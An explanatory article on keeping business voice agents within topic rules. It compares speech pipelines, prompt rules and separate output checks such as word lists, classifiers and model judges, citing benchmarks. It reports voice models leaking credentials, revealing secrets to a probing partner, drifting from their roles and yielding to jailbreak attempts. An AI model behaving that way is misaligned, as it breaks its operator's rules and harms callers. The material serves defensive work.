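# Controlling what a business voice agent may say: topic rules, output checks and the choice of speech pipeline

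## Voice agents and the rules businesses set for them

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation with a caller and can carry out tasks, such as booking an appointment or tracing a parcel. A business that puts one on its phone line usually wants it to avoid certain subjects, such as medical advice at a clinic or investment recommendations at a bank. A topic rule is an instruction that bars the agent from a subject or limits it to a few. How well a business can enforce such a rule depends largely on whether the agent's reply exists as text before the caller hears it, because software can check text and block it before it is spoken.

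A woman calls a clinic to move her appointment to Thursday. The booking agent finds a slot, and she then asks how much ibuprofen she can take for her knee in the meantime. The language model behind the agent could suggest a dose, quite possibly the right one, but the clinic has forbidden medical advice and wants the agent to decline and offer to transfer her to a nurse. The steps between her question and the agent's answer depend on how the clinic's supplier built the agent.

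### The call in three designs

Most practical systems are cascades, or three-stage pipelines, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Speech recognition (speech-to-text) turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis (text-to-speech) reads it aloud. Before the model can answer, the system must detect that the caller has finished. The usual tool is voice activity detection (VAD), software that marks where speech starts and stops. VAD is fast, but it cannot tell a mid-sentence pause from the end of a turn, as Hall (2026) notes in *Voice agent architecture*, a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit. A caller who says "how much ibuprofen can I, um" may get a reply before finishing the question. Hall prefers to add a model that judges from the words so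 far whether the caller is done.

In a cascade, the language model writes its reply as text before any speech is generated, so the clinic's software can check the reply for a forbidden dose and replace it. Retell AI, which sells voice agents to businesses, documents a feature for this. When a reply touches on a prohibited topic, the feature replaces it with a placeholder message before synthesis, and the call continues. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends the cascade (which it calls a "chained voice pipeline") to anyone who wants to inspect or change the text between stages, and to generate speech "only after the workflow reaches an approved answer".

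In the simplest cascade, each stage waits for the previous one to finish, and Hall puts the resulting delay at two to four seconds. To shorten it, production systems stream the language model's words to the synthesizer as they are generated, so synthesis starts before the sentence is complete. The text still comes before the sound, but perhaps by only a few words. If an output check has received only "For an adult, the usual", it has too little text to determine whether the sentence will break a rule.

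A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate text stage in between. Hall's examples are OpenAI's Realtime API and Google's Gemini Live. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), notes that a cascade loses intonation and overlapping talk when it reduces speech to text. Models that work directly on audio can keep these cues, but their internal decisions are harder to see. In the clinic's case, the model produces the dose directly as sound. The service may return a model transcript, which is text that accompanies the model's audio. The research model Moshi also generates an internal text stream alongside its speech, which Xu and colleagues say provides some additional visibility. But because such text accompanies the speech, the clinic has no finished sentence to approve beforehand unless it delays the audio.

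In a split design, an audio-native model, which processes the caller's audio directly, handles the listening or the conversation, and another component supplies the voice or the wording. If the audio-native model only listens and answers in text, a separate synthesizer reads the text aloud, and the clinic can catch the dose just as it could in a cascade. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, the voice model does the talking and hands reasoning and tool use to a backend, a process OpenAI calls delegation. The clinic's software receives the backend's result as text, but OpenAI tells developers that GPT-Live can keep speaking while their application reviews that result, and that they must add playback controls if they need to decide when the user hears audio. If the voice model answers the ibuprofen question itself, without the backend, the clinic is no better able to catch the dose than it would be with a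 speech-to-speech model.

### Why a few hundred milliseconds matter

Reading a reply before speaking it takes time, and people in conversation leave very little time between turns. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues used video recordings of yes-or-no questions and their answers to compare response times in ten languages, including major world languages and those of small indigenous communities. In all ten, speakers tended to avoid both overlap and silence, and each language's average gap was within about 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later overview, gives that mean as 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were fastest at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers were slowest at 469.

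Gaps between speakers on the telephone are of similar length. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) cites an old study of sixteen calls between American friends, with median gaps of 264 to 347 milliseconds depending on how the researchers set their speech detector. It also cites a telephone travel-scheduling task, similar to a booking call, in which English speakers averaged 380 milliseconds. The exact number depends on the method and the kind of talk. *Human turn-taking development* reviews work by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld on 24 languages, which found an average of only 59 milliseconds.

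People can reply this quickly because they start planning early. Preparing even a single word takes more than 600 milliseconds, so Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict the end of the other person's turn and plan their answer while it is still going on. A system that waits for silence loses that head start. Some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a detector that relies only on silence has to wait nearly as long as the usual gap between human speakers before it can be sure that the caller has stopped. Recognition, the language model, synthesis and any check on the reply all come after that. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an account by two OpenAI engineers, explains that detecting the end of a turn too soon cuts the caller off, while detecting it too late makes the agent feel sluggish.

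Callers also read meaning into a delay. In the corpora that Levinson and Torreira review, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with refusals and other unwelcome answers, and in experiments listeners begin to suspect trouble at about 600 milliseconds. In one of their examples, a telephone caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and answers himself, "Probably not." A patient who asks whether Thursday at ten is free and hears two seconds of silence may well draw the same conclusion. This evidence all comes from conversations between people, and callers who know they are talking to a machine may be more patient. Hall's target for developers, under one second, is much looser than the human norm.

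The measure to watch is time to first audio, the delay between the end of the caller's turn and the first sound of the reply. Suppliers define the term differently. Hall uses it only for the synthesis stage, counting from when the synthesizer receives text, which leaves out most of the caller's wait. A short time to first audio also doesn't guarantee an early answer. Liu and colleagues built a cascade in which a small model supplies a connective such as "well," while a larger model is still composing the answer. The connective doesn't commit the business to anything, and a check could run while it fills the silence.

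Callers also interrupt. If the agent reads back the wrong day, the caller will say "no, Thursday" over it, and a turn-based system has to detect the new speech, cancel the playback and go back to listening. A full-duplex system, such as GPT-Live, has no fixed turns and can listen and speak at the same time. Interruptions complicate rule enforcement because the caller may not hear everything the agent composed. A log may contain a forbidden sentence when the caller heard only two harmless words of it, or a compulsory notice that the caller talked over.

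### The kinds of rule

Businesses' rules come in several kinds, and they differ in what counts as a breach.

| Kind of rule | Example | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | A clinic's agent gives no medical advice | Any answer to the dose question, in whatever words |
| Permitted subjects only | The agent handles bookings, opening hours and directions | Anything off the list, including a chat about football |
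| Forbidden words | The agent never calls itself a nurse | The word itself, used of the agent |
| Forbidden promises | An airline's agent offers no refund outside the published policy | A commitment that the firm has not authorized |
| Confidential facts | The agent does not reveal one patient's appointments to another caller | The fact reaching the wrong person |
| Required wording | The agent announces that it is an AI | Leaving the words out, or losing them to an interruption |

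Bans on specific words are the easiest rules to enforce, because a program can search for the words. Some of these bans are based on statutes. The California Board of Psychology advises that a state law, AB 489, prohibits using AI to give health information while letting people believe that it comes from a licensed professional, and that protected titles and clinical terminology can create that belief.

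Subjects are much harder to control, because they have no fixed vocabulary. "Two should be fine" contains no medical word, but it is medical advice when it answers the question about ibuprofen. "Please bring your ibuprofen with you on Thursday" names the drug without giving any advice. If the clinic lists permitted subjects instead, it doesn't have to foresee every bad topic, but the agent will turn away harmless questions that nobody thought to allow. ElevenLabs, another supplier of voice agents, tells its customers to use the agent's instructions both to name topics to avoid and to restrict the agent's scope.

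Judging whether an agent may make a promise or share a confidential fact requires knowledge from outside the conversation. Promising a refund within 90 days may be correct at one firm and a costly invention at another, depending on the firm's policy. Whether the agent may share a confidential fact depends on who is calling. It may tell a patient the time of her appointment, for example, but not tell her employer. ElevenLabs suggests putting such details behind a tool call that first verifies the caller's identity, which keeps them out of the conversation until the caller is verified.

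Some rules require particular wording, so an agent can break them by leaving something out. For example, AB 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) covers clinics and other health care providers that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients. In audio communications, the provider must give a spoken disclaimer at the start and end, along with instructions for reaching a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed human has read and reviewed the communication, which is hardly possible in a live call, or if the communication concerns appointment scheduling or billing. A clinic can therefore avoid the requirement with a topic rule that limits its agent to bookings, but it may have to give the disclaimer if the agent starts discussing doses. Where the requirement applies, the closing disclaimer is hard to guarantee by phone because callers hang up once they have what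 they wanted.

All of these are separate from the model provider's own rules. A provider such as OpenAI polices harmful content for all its customers. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, and in higher-risk cases its safeguards can end the voice conversation. But a filter for dangerous content should allow an answer about an ordinary dose of ibuprofen, which a general-purpose assistant can properly give. The rule against giving it is the clinic's, so the clinic has to enforce it.

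Retell AI offers both sorts side by side. Its menu of prohibited output topics has nine entries, most of them general harms such as harassment, violence and self-harm. One entry, "regulated professional advice", covers legal, medical and financial advice and would suit the clinic. No entry covers refunds, unannounced prices or competitors' names. Those rules differ between businesses, so a ready-made category could hardly capture them.

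### Why firms set them

A firm may have to pay for what its agent tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, booking a flight after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Its reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation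 because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The sum was small, the tribunal's rulings do not bind the courts, and the dispute was about typed text, but the reasoning fits a telephone agent at least as well. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, even though Moffatt had a link to the correct policy on the screen, which a caller would not have.

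In licensed professions, the law may forbid an AI agent from answering a question, even correctly. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in that state, so AI may not diagnose or treat patients. The analysis covers AB 1979, a bill that became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). The July 2 version that the Board examined barred clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a professional license, but let them use it to send reminders or help patients find information at their request. Lawyers would have to decide whether reading out the dose on a packet counts as treatment or as finding information. If a clinic forbids the whole subject, its booking agent does not have to decide this during a call. Securities firms have a similar reason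 to restrict what their agents say. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, requires them to supervise what their chatbots tell investors. If a broker uses AI to recommend a security to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest, the federal conduct standard for such recommendations, applies.

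## Writing topic rules into the model's instructions

The simplest way to apply any of these rules is to tell the model about it. A voice agent normally has a system prompt, which is text that the business writes and the software places before the conversation. The prompt describes the agent's job, tools and manner, and a topic rule adds a few sentences. In a cascade, the language model reads the prompt before the transcript of the caller's words. A speech-to-speech model also takes its prompt as text, although it receives the caller's side as sound. A split design may have separate prompts for the voice model and the backend, so the business has to decide where to put the rule.

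### Whose instructions come first

Callers also give the model instructions, such as "Move me to Thursday" or "just tell me the dose, I won't hold you to it." The model receives the clinic's text and the caller's words as a single input, with markers showing which part came from whom. Nothing in a language model's design makes it follow the clinic over the caller, so model makers have to train it to do so. Without that training, a caller could get around a topic rule by asking for an exception.

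OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It last revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those limits. Here, the clinic and its supplier are the developer, and the caller is the user. She can choose the day of her appointment but can't lift the ban on medical advice.

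OpenAI (2025) wrote in an earlier version of the Model Spec that a model should obey developers and users except where their instructions fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. A rule that only narrows what an agent discusses will seldom fall into one of these categories, because it asks the model to do less. The principle probably still holds, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found the new document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

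The clinic's authority over its agent has limits. The revised Spec lists honesty and care among its five core values. Newsroom America explains honesty as being truthful about what the model knows and does, and care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. On a natural reading, the clinic may stop its agent from discussing ibuprofen, but the agent should admit that it is declining rather than pretend to misunderstand the question. It also should not respond to a caller who mentions chest pain by simply offering an appointment next Thursday.

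All this describes OpenAI's aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, quotes the company as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only actual use will show how closely they follow it.

### Two versions of the clinic's rule

The clinic could write its rule as a list of forbidden subjects:

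> Do not give medical advice. This includes doses, side effects, diagnoses, test results, and whether a symptom needs treatment. If a caller asks about any of these, say: "I can't help with that on this line, but I can put you through to a nurse." If the caller agrees, transfer the call.

Or it could list what the agent may discuss:

> Help only with opening hours, directions to the clinic, and booking, moving or cancelling appointments. If a caller asks about anything else, say: "I can only help with appointments and visits, but I can put you through to the front desk." If the caller agrees, transfer the call.

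Both versions cover the question about ibuprofen, but they differ on questions that nobody at the clinic thought of. Suppose the caller asks whether she should skip breakfast before Thursday's blood test. Fasting isn't among the examples in the forbidden list, so the model may well answer from general knowledge, and the answer may be wrong for that particular test. If the model follows the permitted list strictly, it sends her to the front desk, where a member of staff reads her a note that was already in the booking record. Either version could be fixed with an extra line telling the model to read out any preparation notes in the record word for word and add nothing.

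A less obvious weakness of a permitted list is that a permitted question can lead the agent into a topic that isn't on the list. "Which of your doctors should I see about my knee?" is about booking, so the agent is allowed to answer it, but in answering it may start to judge what is wrong with the knee. The forbidden list gives the model a reason to stop there, but it doesn't rule out a long conversation about football, as the permitted list does. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. That is a sensible aim, but the clinic can't tell in advance what the model will decide.

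Both versions fix the wording of the refusal. A model that writes its own refusal may decline politely but then add that most adults take two, which breaks the rule. A fixed sentence also stays short, which matters more on the phone because callers can't skip ahead as they could when reading on a screen.

The forbidden list makes handover simpler because everything on it is medical, so a nurse is the right person to take the call. With the permitted list, a caller with a billing problem and a caller with a reaction to a new drug both go to the front desk, unless the clinic adds separate destinations. With either list, the instruction "transfer the call" works only if someone has connected the agent to a transfer tool and the model uses it, rather than just saying that it is transferring the call. The clinic also needs an instruction for times when no nurse is available, such as nine in the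 evening.

Neither version covers emergencies. The clinic should add a line that overrides the rest and instructs the agent to tell anyone who describes an emergency to call 911. The agent will then have to make a small medical judgment after all, because it must recognize an emergency to follow that line.

The two forms work well together. ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* documentation includes a sample prompt with three rules. They limit the agent to publicly documented information about ElevenLabs' products, pricing and features, forbid speculation about unreleased features and future prices, and tell the agent to explain its limits and offer human help when it can't resolve a problem. For the clinic, a permitted list would exclude football, and a short forbidden list would cover advice that comes up during a booking.

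ElevenLabs also advises customers to put their most important rules under a separate "# Guardrails" heading, which it says models give extra weight. It offers no measurements to support this, but the heading is easy to add.

### Drift in long calls

The system prompt stays at the beginning while the conversation after it grows. After a caller has talked for ten minutes about her knee, her insurance and the parking, she has said far more words than the clinic's rule contains. ElevenLabs warns that agents are more likely to drift from their instructions in long or complex conversations. Its Focus Guardrail feature is meant to counter this by reinforcing the system prompt as the call goes on. ElevenLabs doesn't describe how the feature does this, but one way would be to repeat the main instructions close to the caller's latest words.

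The Focus Guardrail gives the model a stronger reminder, which the model may still not follow. It doesn't check anything and can't stop a reply, so its name is a little misleading. A guardrail usually means a check, separate from the model that writes the reply, that judges text or audio against a rule and triggers an action. ElevenLabs includes the feature at no extra charge and lists its effect on delay as "minimal", but warns that a highly customized prompt may not work properly with it switched on.

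### Obedience in speech and in text

A model that follows a rule in a typed chat may not follow it in a spoken one. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave audio-native models the same requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. It tested eight model variants in English and Chinese, one of which, GPT-4o-Audio, accepted only speech.

Refusals of harmful requests carried over well from text to speech. The five open variants and GPT-4o-Audio all refused more than 91% of them. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate, 82.5% on English text, but refused 92.1% in speech. Attempts to talk the models out of their safeguards lowered refusal rates in both text and speech.

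This is only mildly reassuring for a clinic, because the benchmark's harmful requests test the model makers' own rules, not the clinic's ban on discussing doses.

To test how models handle secrets, Wang and colleagues gave them requests that contained a credential, such as an account number, and counted how often the reply restated it. Gemini-3-Pro did so in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clean speech, and Gemini-3-Flash in 68.5% and 89.8%. The five open variants restated the credential slightly less often in speech than in text, though still in 62% to 75% of cases, so the sharp increase applies to the two Gemini models and not to speech in general. The test also differs from a clinic's confidentiality rule, because the user supplied the credential and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. A booking agent correctly does much the same thing when it reads a phone number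 back to the caller.

When asked to detect sensitive content in English speech, Gemini-3-Flash was right 98.0% of the time, yet it leaked the credential for 88.8% of the same inputs. A model can evidently recognize a problem when asked about it and still make the error while answering a request, which bears directly on the choice between instructions and separate checks.

Models also often fail to follow rules that depend on who is calling. In another part of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues reminded each model in the system prompt that the right answer might depend on the speaker's identity, manner of speaking or surroundings. They then played requests in a child's voice, such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the models given audio, warned or declined because of the child in only 49.3% of cases. The best text model, told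 in writing that the speaker was a child, did so in 92.5%. The reminder contained no instruction about children, so an explicit rule might work better. Still, a clinic that tells its agent not to discuss appointments with children shouldn't assume that the agent will apply the rule when it hears a child's voice.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a business agent's situation, because its models had to follow a role written in a prompt. The study connected pairs of full-duplex models so that each heard the other live. It recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations across 140 scenarios, using the open models PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. For comparison, it ran four of the tasks between text models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each figure below is the share of conversations in which the model or pair succeeded.

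| Task | Three speech models | Two text models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the assigned role | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Combine two sets of facts to find the right answer | 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Obtain permission from an evasive partner | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Get a secret out of a partner told to keep it | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.53 to 0.68 |

Raon's smallest shortfall across the four tasks was in keeping a role, where it scored 0.20 below Qwen3-8B, the text model its developers built it on. The scoring was lenient because a model that only partly kept its role still counted as a success. The judge was another language model, Claude Opus 5, which agreed with the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of a sample.

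In a variant of the role task, the partner kept changing the subject. In one scenario, a cook tries to rescue a split sauce while a neighbor talks about an escaped dog, much as a booking agent might have to deal with a talkative caller. PersonaPlex's score fell from 0.51 to 0.29, MiniCPM-o's barely changed, and Raon's rose from 0.68 to 0.83. A model can keep its role by ignoring what the partner says, as Kim and colleagues point out, but a clinic needs an agent that responds to its callers.

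The secret-keeping task is closer to a confidentiality rule than anything in VoxSafeBench. The prompt gives one model, playing a receptionist at a holiday park, the name of a guest's cottage and forbids it to reveal the name, while the other model tries to find it out. MiniCPM-o revealed the name in 29% of conversations, PersonaPlex in 38% and Raon in 48%. The pairs of text models revealed it even more often, but this may be partly because the model seeking the name pressed harder for it. Text models were also more forward in the permission task, where they made their request in 68% to 90% of conversations, compared with 16% to 39% for the speech models.

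These figures come from small research models in one-minute conversations with other models, so they don't transfer to a commercial agent talking to a patient, though the general pattern may. Kim and colleagues cite a similar gap between commercial voice agents and a text model on tool-use tasks in the τ-Voice benchmark, which is relevant here because the clinic's transfer to a nurse is a tool call. Their evidence on drift is mixed. When they lengthened the conversations from 30 seconds to two minutes, Raon's role score fell from 0.71 to 0.67, while the score for PersonaPlex, which was slow to adopt its role, rose from 0.46 to 0.56.

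Neither study tests a business's topic rules, and nor does *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which examines instructions about when to speak, such as staying silent until the caller has finished. Gemini Live, the best of the six full-duplex systems tested, complied in 64.4% of 912 cases. The paper's method is still useful for testing topic rules, because the cases were also run without the instruction. Only four of the 30 combinations of system and instruction showed a statistically significant improvement when the instruction was present. Fun-Audio-Chat listened silently in 90.7% of cases when told to, and slightly more often when not told to. A clinic that hears its agent decline a question about doses should remove the rule and ask again, to see whether the agent would have declined anyway.

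### What the prompt can't provide

There is little reason to leave a topic rule out of the prompt. It works in every design, including speech-to-speech, and it adds no noticeable delay because it adds no step between the caller's question and the reply.

A rule in the instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply, but the clinic can test how often it does. OpenAI describes how it grades its own models against the Model Spec, and the clinic could use the same procedure. An automated grader receives the conversation and a rubric and scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and OpenAI converts the median score into a pass or a fail. The clinic could write a rubric for medical advice and run a few hundred questions through its agent, including harmless ones that the agent ought to answer.

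An agent can pass every test and still break the rule in real calls. If it broke the rule in 1% of such calls, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 300 tests without a breach. For a clinic that receives 200 questions about doses a month, a 1% breach rate would mean about two answers a month that break the rule. The test also covers only the kinds of question that its writers thought of.

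The prompt doesn't produce an independent record of violations either. When an agent gives out a dose, nothing flags the violation, and the clinic learns of it only if someone reviews the call. Reading the model's own text may not be enough. Kim and colleagues ran speech recognition on Raon's audio and found that in roughly 5% of sessions, the text was a coherent conversation while the audio was fluent nonsense about something else. ElevenLabs logs every violation that its separate checks catch, and it tells customers to put the most critical rules both in the prompt and in a check that judges each reply.

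## How a topic check decides that a reply breaks a rule

A separate check takes a piece of text and a rule and returns a verdict, often just "block" or "allow". Other software then acts on the verdict.

Suppose the clinic's agent answers the question about ibuprofen with "Two should be fine, as long as you take them with food." The check should block that reply but pass a refusal such as "I can't advise you on ibuprofen, but I can put you through to a nurse." A word list, a small trained classifier and a language model can each get this wrong in different ways.

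### Word lists and patterns

The simplest check searches the text for listed words. Google calls this list a blocklist in CX Agent Studio, its tool for building customer-service agents. Google's documentation describes three ways of matching: whole words, any mention, and regular expressions, which are patterns that describe many strings at once. The clinic can apply the list to what callers say, what the agent replies, or both.

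If the clinic lists "ibuprofen", "dose", "milligrams" and "tablet", the check wrongly passes "Two should be fine, as long as you take them with food", which contains none of those words. It also wrongly blocks the refusal, because the refusal names the drug.

A regular expression helps a little. The pattern `\d+ ?mg` matches any number followed by "mg", so it catches "400 mg" without flagging drug names. But it misses "four hundred milligrams", and a voice agent may well write numbers that way if it is prompted to spell them out for the synthesizer. The clinic can add a pattern for that too, but no pattern can determine whether "two" refers to tablets or to visitors.

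Lists work better for the rule that the agent must never call itself a nurse. The clinic should search for "I'm a nurse" and "I am a nurse", because banning the word "nurse" would also block every offer to transfer a caller to one. The search is fast enough, since pattern matching takes microseconds according to Uniphore's *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, a software vendor's account of its own system.

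### Small classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It usually returns a score, and the software flags the reply when the score passes a threshold. The clinic's supplier would collect several hundred replies, label each as medical advice or not, and train a small model on them. The model can learn patterns that nobody listed, such as "should be fine" appearing near "take them with food", so it has a fair chance of catching the reply about two tablets.

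Uniphore uses classifiers with 67 million and 307 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reports that each check takes 40 to 50 milliseconds. It reports 600 milliseconds or more for models with at least 8 billion parameters, even on optimized hardware. These figures come from a vendor and cover checks for unsafe content and attempts to manipulate the agent, which are more standard tasks than checking a clinic's own rule.

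A classifier of this sort learns the rule only from its training examples, so if the clinic decides to let its agent read out preparation notes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares designs for checking Uber's customer-facing agents. The trained classifier performed well on the agents in its training data but worse on new agents or changed rules. Comparing each message with stored examples by numerical similarity was the fastest method, but it performed poorly on requests unlike any of the examples.

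A classifier's most likely mistake is to pass a violation that looks like permitted business. "Come at ten, don't eat after midnight, and skip your blood pressure tablets that morning" reads like an ordinary appointment instruction, but its last clause is medical advice. A classifier trained mostly on blatant violations could easily miss it.

### A language model as the judge

The clinic can also give a language model the reply and the rule in plain words, and ask whether the reply breaks the rule. CX Agent Studio accepts rules as natural-language instructions, or as code that runs on the model's output. ElevenLabs sends each reply to what it calls a lightweight model, and one of its sample rules is that a healthcare receptionist should not give medical advice. The clinic might write "Block any reply that tells a caller whether to take a medicine, when, or how much," and can change the rule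 by editing that sentence.

A judge of this kind can recognize "Two should be fine, as long as you take them with food" as a dose, especially if it is also given the caller's question. The question matters more for shorter replies, because "Two should be fine" would be an acceptable answer to a caller who asks how many relatives she can bring. Pal and colleagues' check so far judges each turn separately, and they list the use of earlier turns as future work.

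Language models make a subtler version of the word list's mistake. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies. A common error was to match words in the conversation without checking who had said them or whether the speaker had denied them. Even GPT-5.5, the best model overall, sometimes treated a negated statement as if the chatbot had endorsed it. A model that makes this error might block "I can't tell you whether two is safe" because the sentence contains most of a forbidden answer. If the clinic always words its refusal the same way, its software can let that exact sentence through without sending it to the model.

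In the main test, each model had to name every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, in 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and in 12.9% when the policy also relied on invented concepts. This is much harder than the clinic's task, because a typical conversation broke five or six rules out of 16 or more, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The drop caused by exceptions is still relevant because "No medical advice, except preparation notes read word for word" contains an exception, and models often used exceptions where they didn't apply.

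Smaller judges did far better with one rule at a time. On policies with exceptions, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model built for custom policies, scored 12.1% when it applied the whole policy at once and 64.7% when it judged each rule separately. The measure gives some credit for near misses. A clinic with six rules and a small judge should therefore probably run six checks. ElevenLabs already evaluates each custom rule separately and in parallel, and charges for each evaluation.

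### Rules against ordinary things

The clinic's ban is hard for a judge to apply because it covers answers that are normally harmless. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models on policies that forbade content they would usually classify as safe. The models gave the right verdict in only 38% to 57% of those cases, compared with 89% to 95% when the policy allowed safe content. The 57% came from a model that the paper's own team had trained for the task.

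In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found a similar problem when they took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and asked models for a new verdict. The verdict should then have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when they reordered the rules. That model comes from *DynaGuard* (2025), a project to enforce customers' own policies that also produced a dataset of 40,000 policies.

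The clinic can test its check the same way as its prompt, by removing the rule about medicines and running the check again. If the check still blocks the reply about two tablets, it is reacting to something other than the rule, and rewording the rule may have little effect.

A topic check works better when it reasons before giving a verdict, but the reasoning takes time. Li and colleagues trained a model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps instead of written sentences, which made it about 11 times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

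A judge without written reasoning can be much faster than Uniphore's 600 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues measured a median of 95 milliseconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, a small unit of text. Ordinary models of 7 and 8 billion parameters took about 170 milliseconds. The check outputs a single token, and about 93% of its input is the same instructions and policy every time, so the server can reuse that part of the computation. But Uber runs the model on its own servers. Models it used through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services couldn't consistently answer within 100 milliseconds, and a clinic's supplier may well depend on such services.

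The Uber team also compared a list of permitted requests with a list of forbidden ones, both written in plain words for the model to interpret. The permitted list, after one revision, caught 93.5% of messages outside an agent's job, while the forbidden list caught only 14.5%. This gap overstates the advantage for a business like the clinic, because Uber's forbidden list mainly described attacks, whereas the clinic's would name subjects, and because the team labelled its test messages according to the same permitted list that the check used. Using both lists raised the share caught to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

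### Precision, recall and the topic-control models

Two measures describe how well a check works:

- Recall is the share of real violations that the check catches.
- Precision is the share of the check's triggers that are real violations.

A check that blocks every reply has perfect recall but very low precision. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

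*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) made topic control a training task of its own. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health and banking. Each conversation came with instructions about what the chatbot could discuss. The models then wrote "distractors", user messages that pull the conversation off topic. In one example, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's license.

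The researchers first used the data to train chatbots to decline such messages themselves. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo declined 74% of the distractors that GPT-4 had written, but only 52.5% of a harder set of 100 that two human experts wrote for banking conversations. A model trained on the data declined 99.2% of the first set and 74.7% of the second. The human-written distractors stayed closer to the conversation, much as a question about beaches near Miami follows naturally from a conversation about a flight there. These models are old, but the drop is a good reason for the clinic to test any check with closely related distractors that its own receptionists write.

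NVIDIA later used the dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter check called Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl. It receives the business's instructions and the conversation up to the user's latest message, and returns "on-topic" or "off-topic". It classifies only that message, so it could flag the question about ibuprofen before the agent answers. It would miss unrequested medical advice in the agent's reply to a permitted question.

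NVIDIA's newer checks can judge replies as well. The *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model from November 2025 that was trained partly on the same dataset. It reports an average F1 of 0.857 on custom policies, or 0.868 if the model first writes a one-sentence reason. NVIDIA has since marked the hosted version of the model as deprecated.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a more recent model. On custom policies it scores 0.84 for finance and 0.86 for tax. Reasoning raises these scores to 0.85 and 0.89, but lowers the score for film production from 0.86 to 0.73. Health care isn't among the fields NVIDIA lists. NVIDIA's sample policy loosens the model's usual standards by allowing general health advice that the model would otherwise flag. The clinic needs to tighten those standards, which *SingGuard* found to be harder than loosening them.

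Scores on customers' real messages can be much lower. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built an off-topic check for a cash-management chatbot at JPMorgan Chase. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 real, harmless questions and 250 off-topic ones generated by a language model, then tested it on 200 real questions, 46 of them off-topic. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.66. GPT-5.2, given a written description of the rule, scored 0.45.

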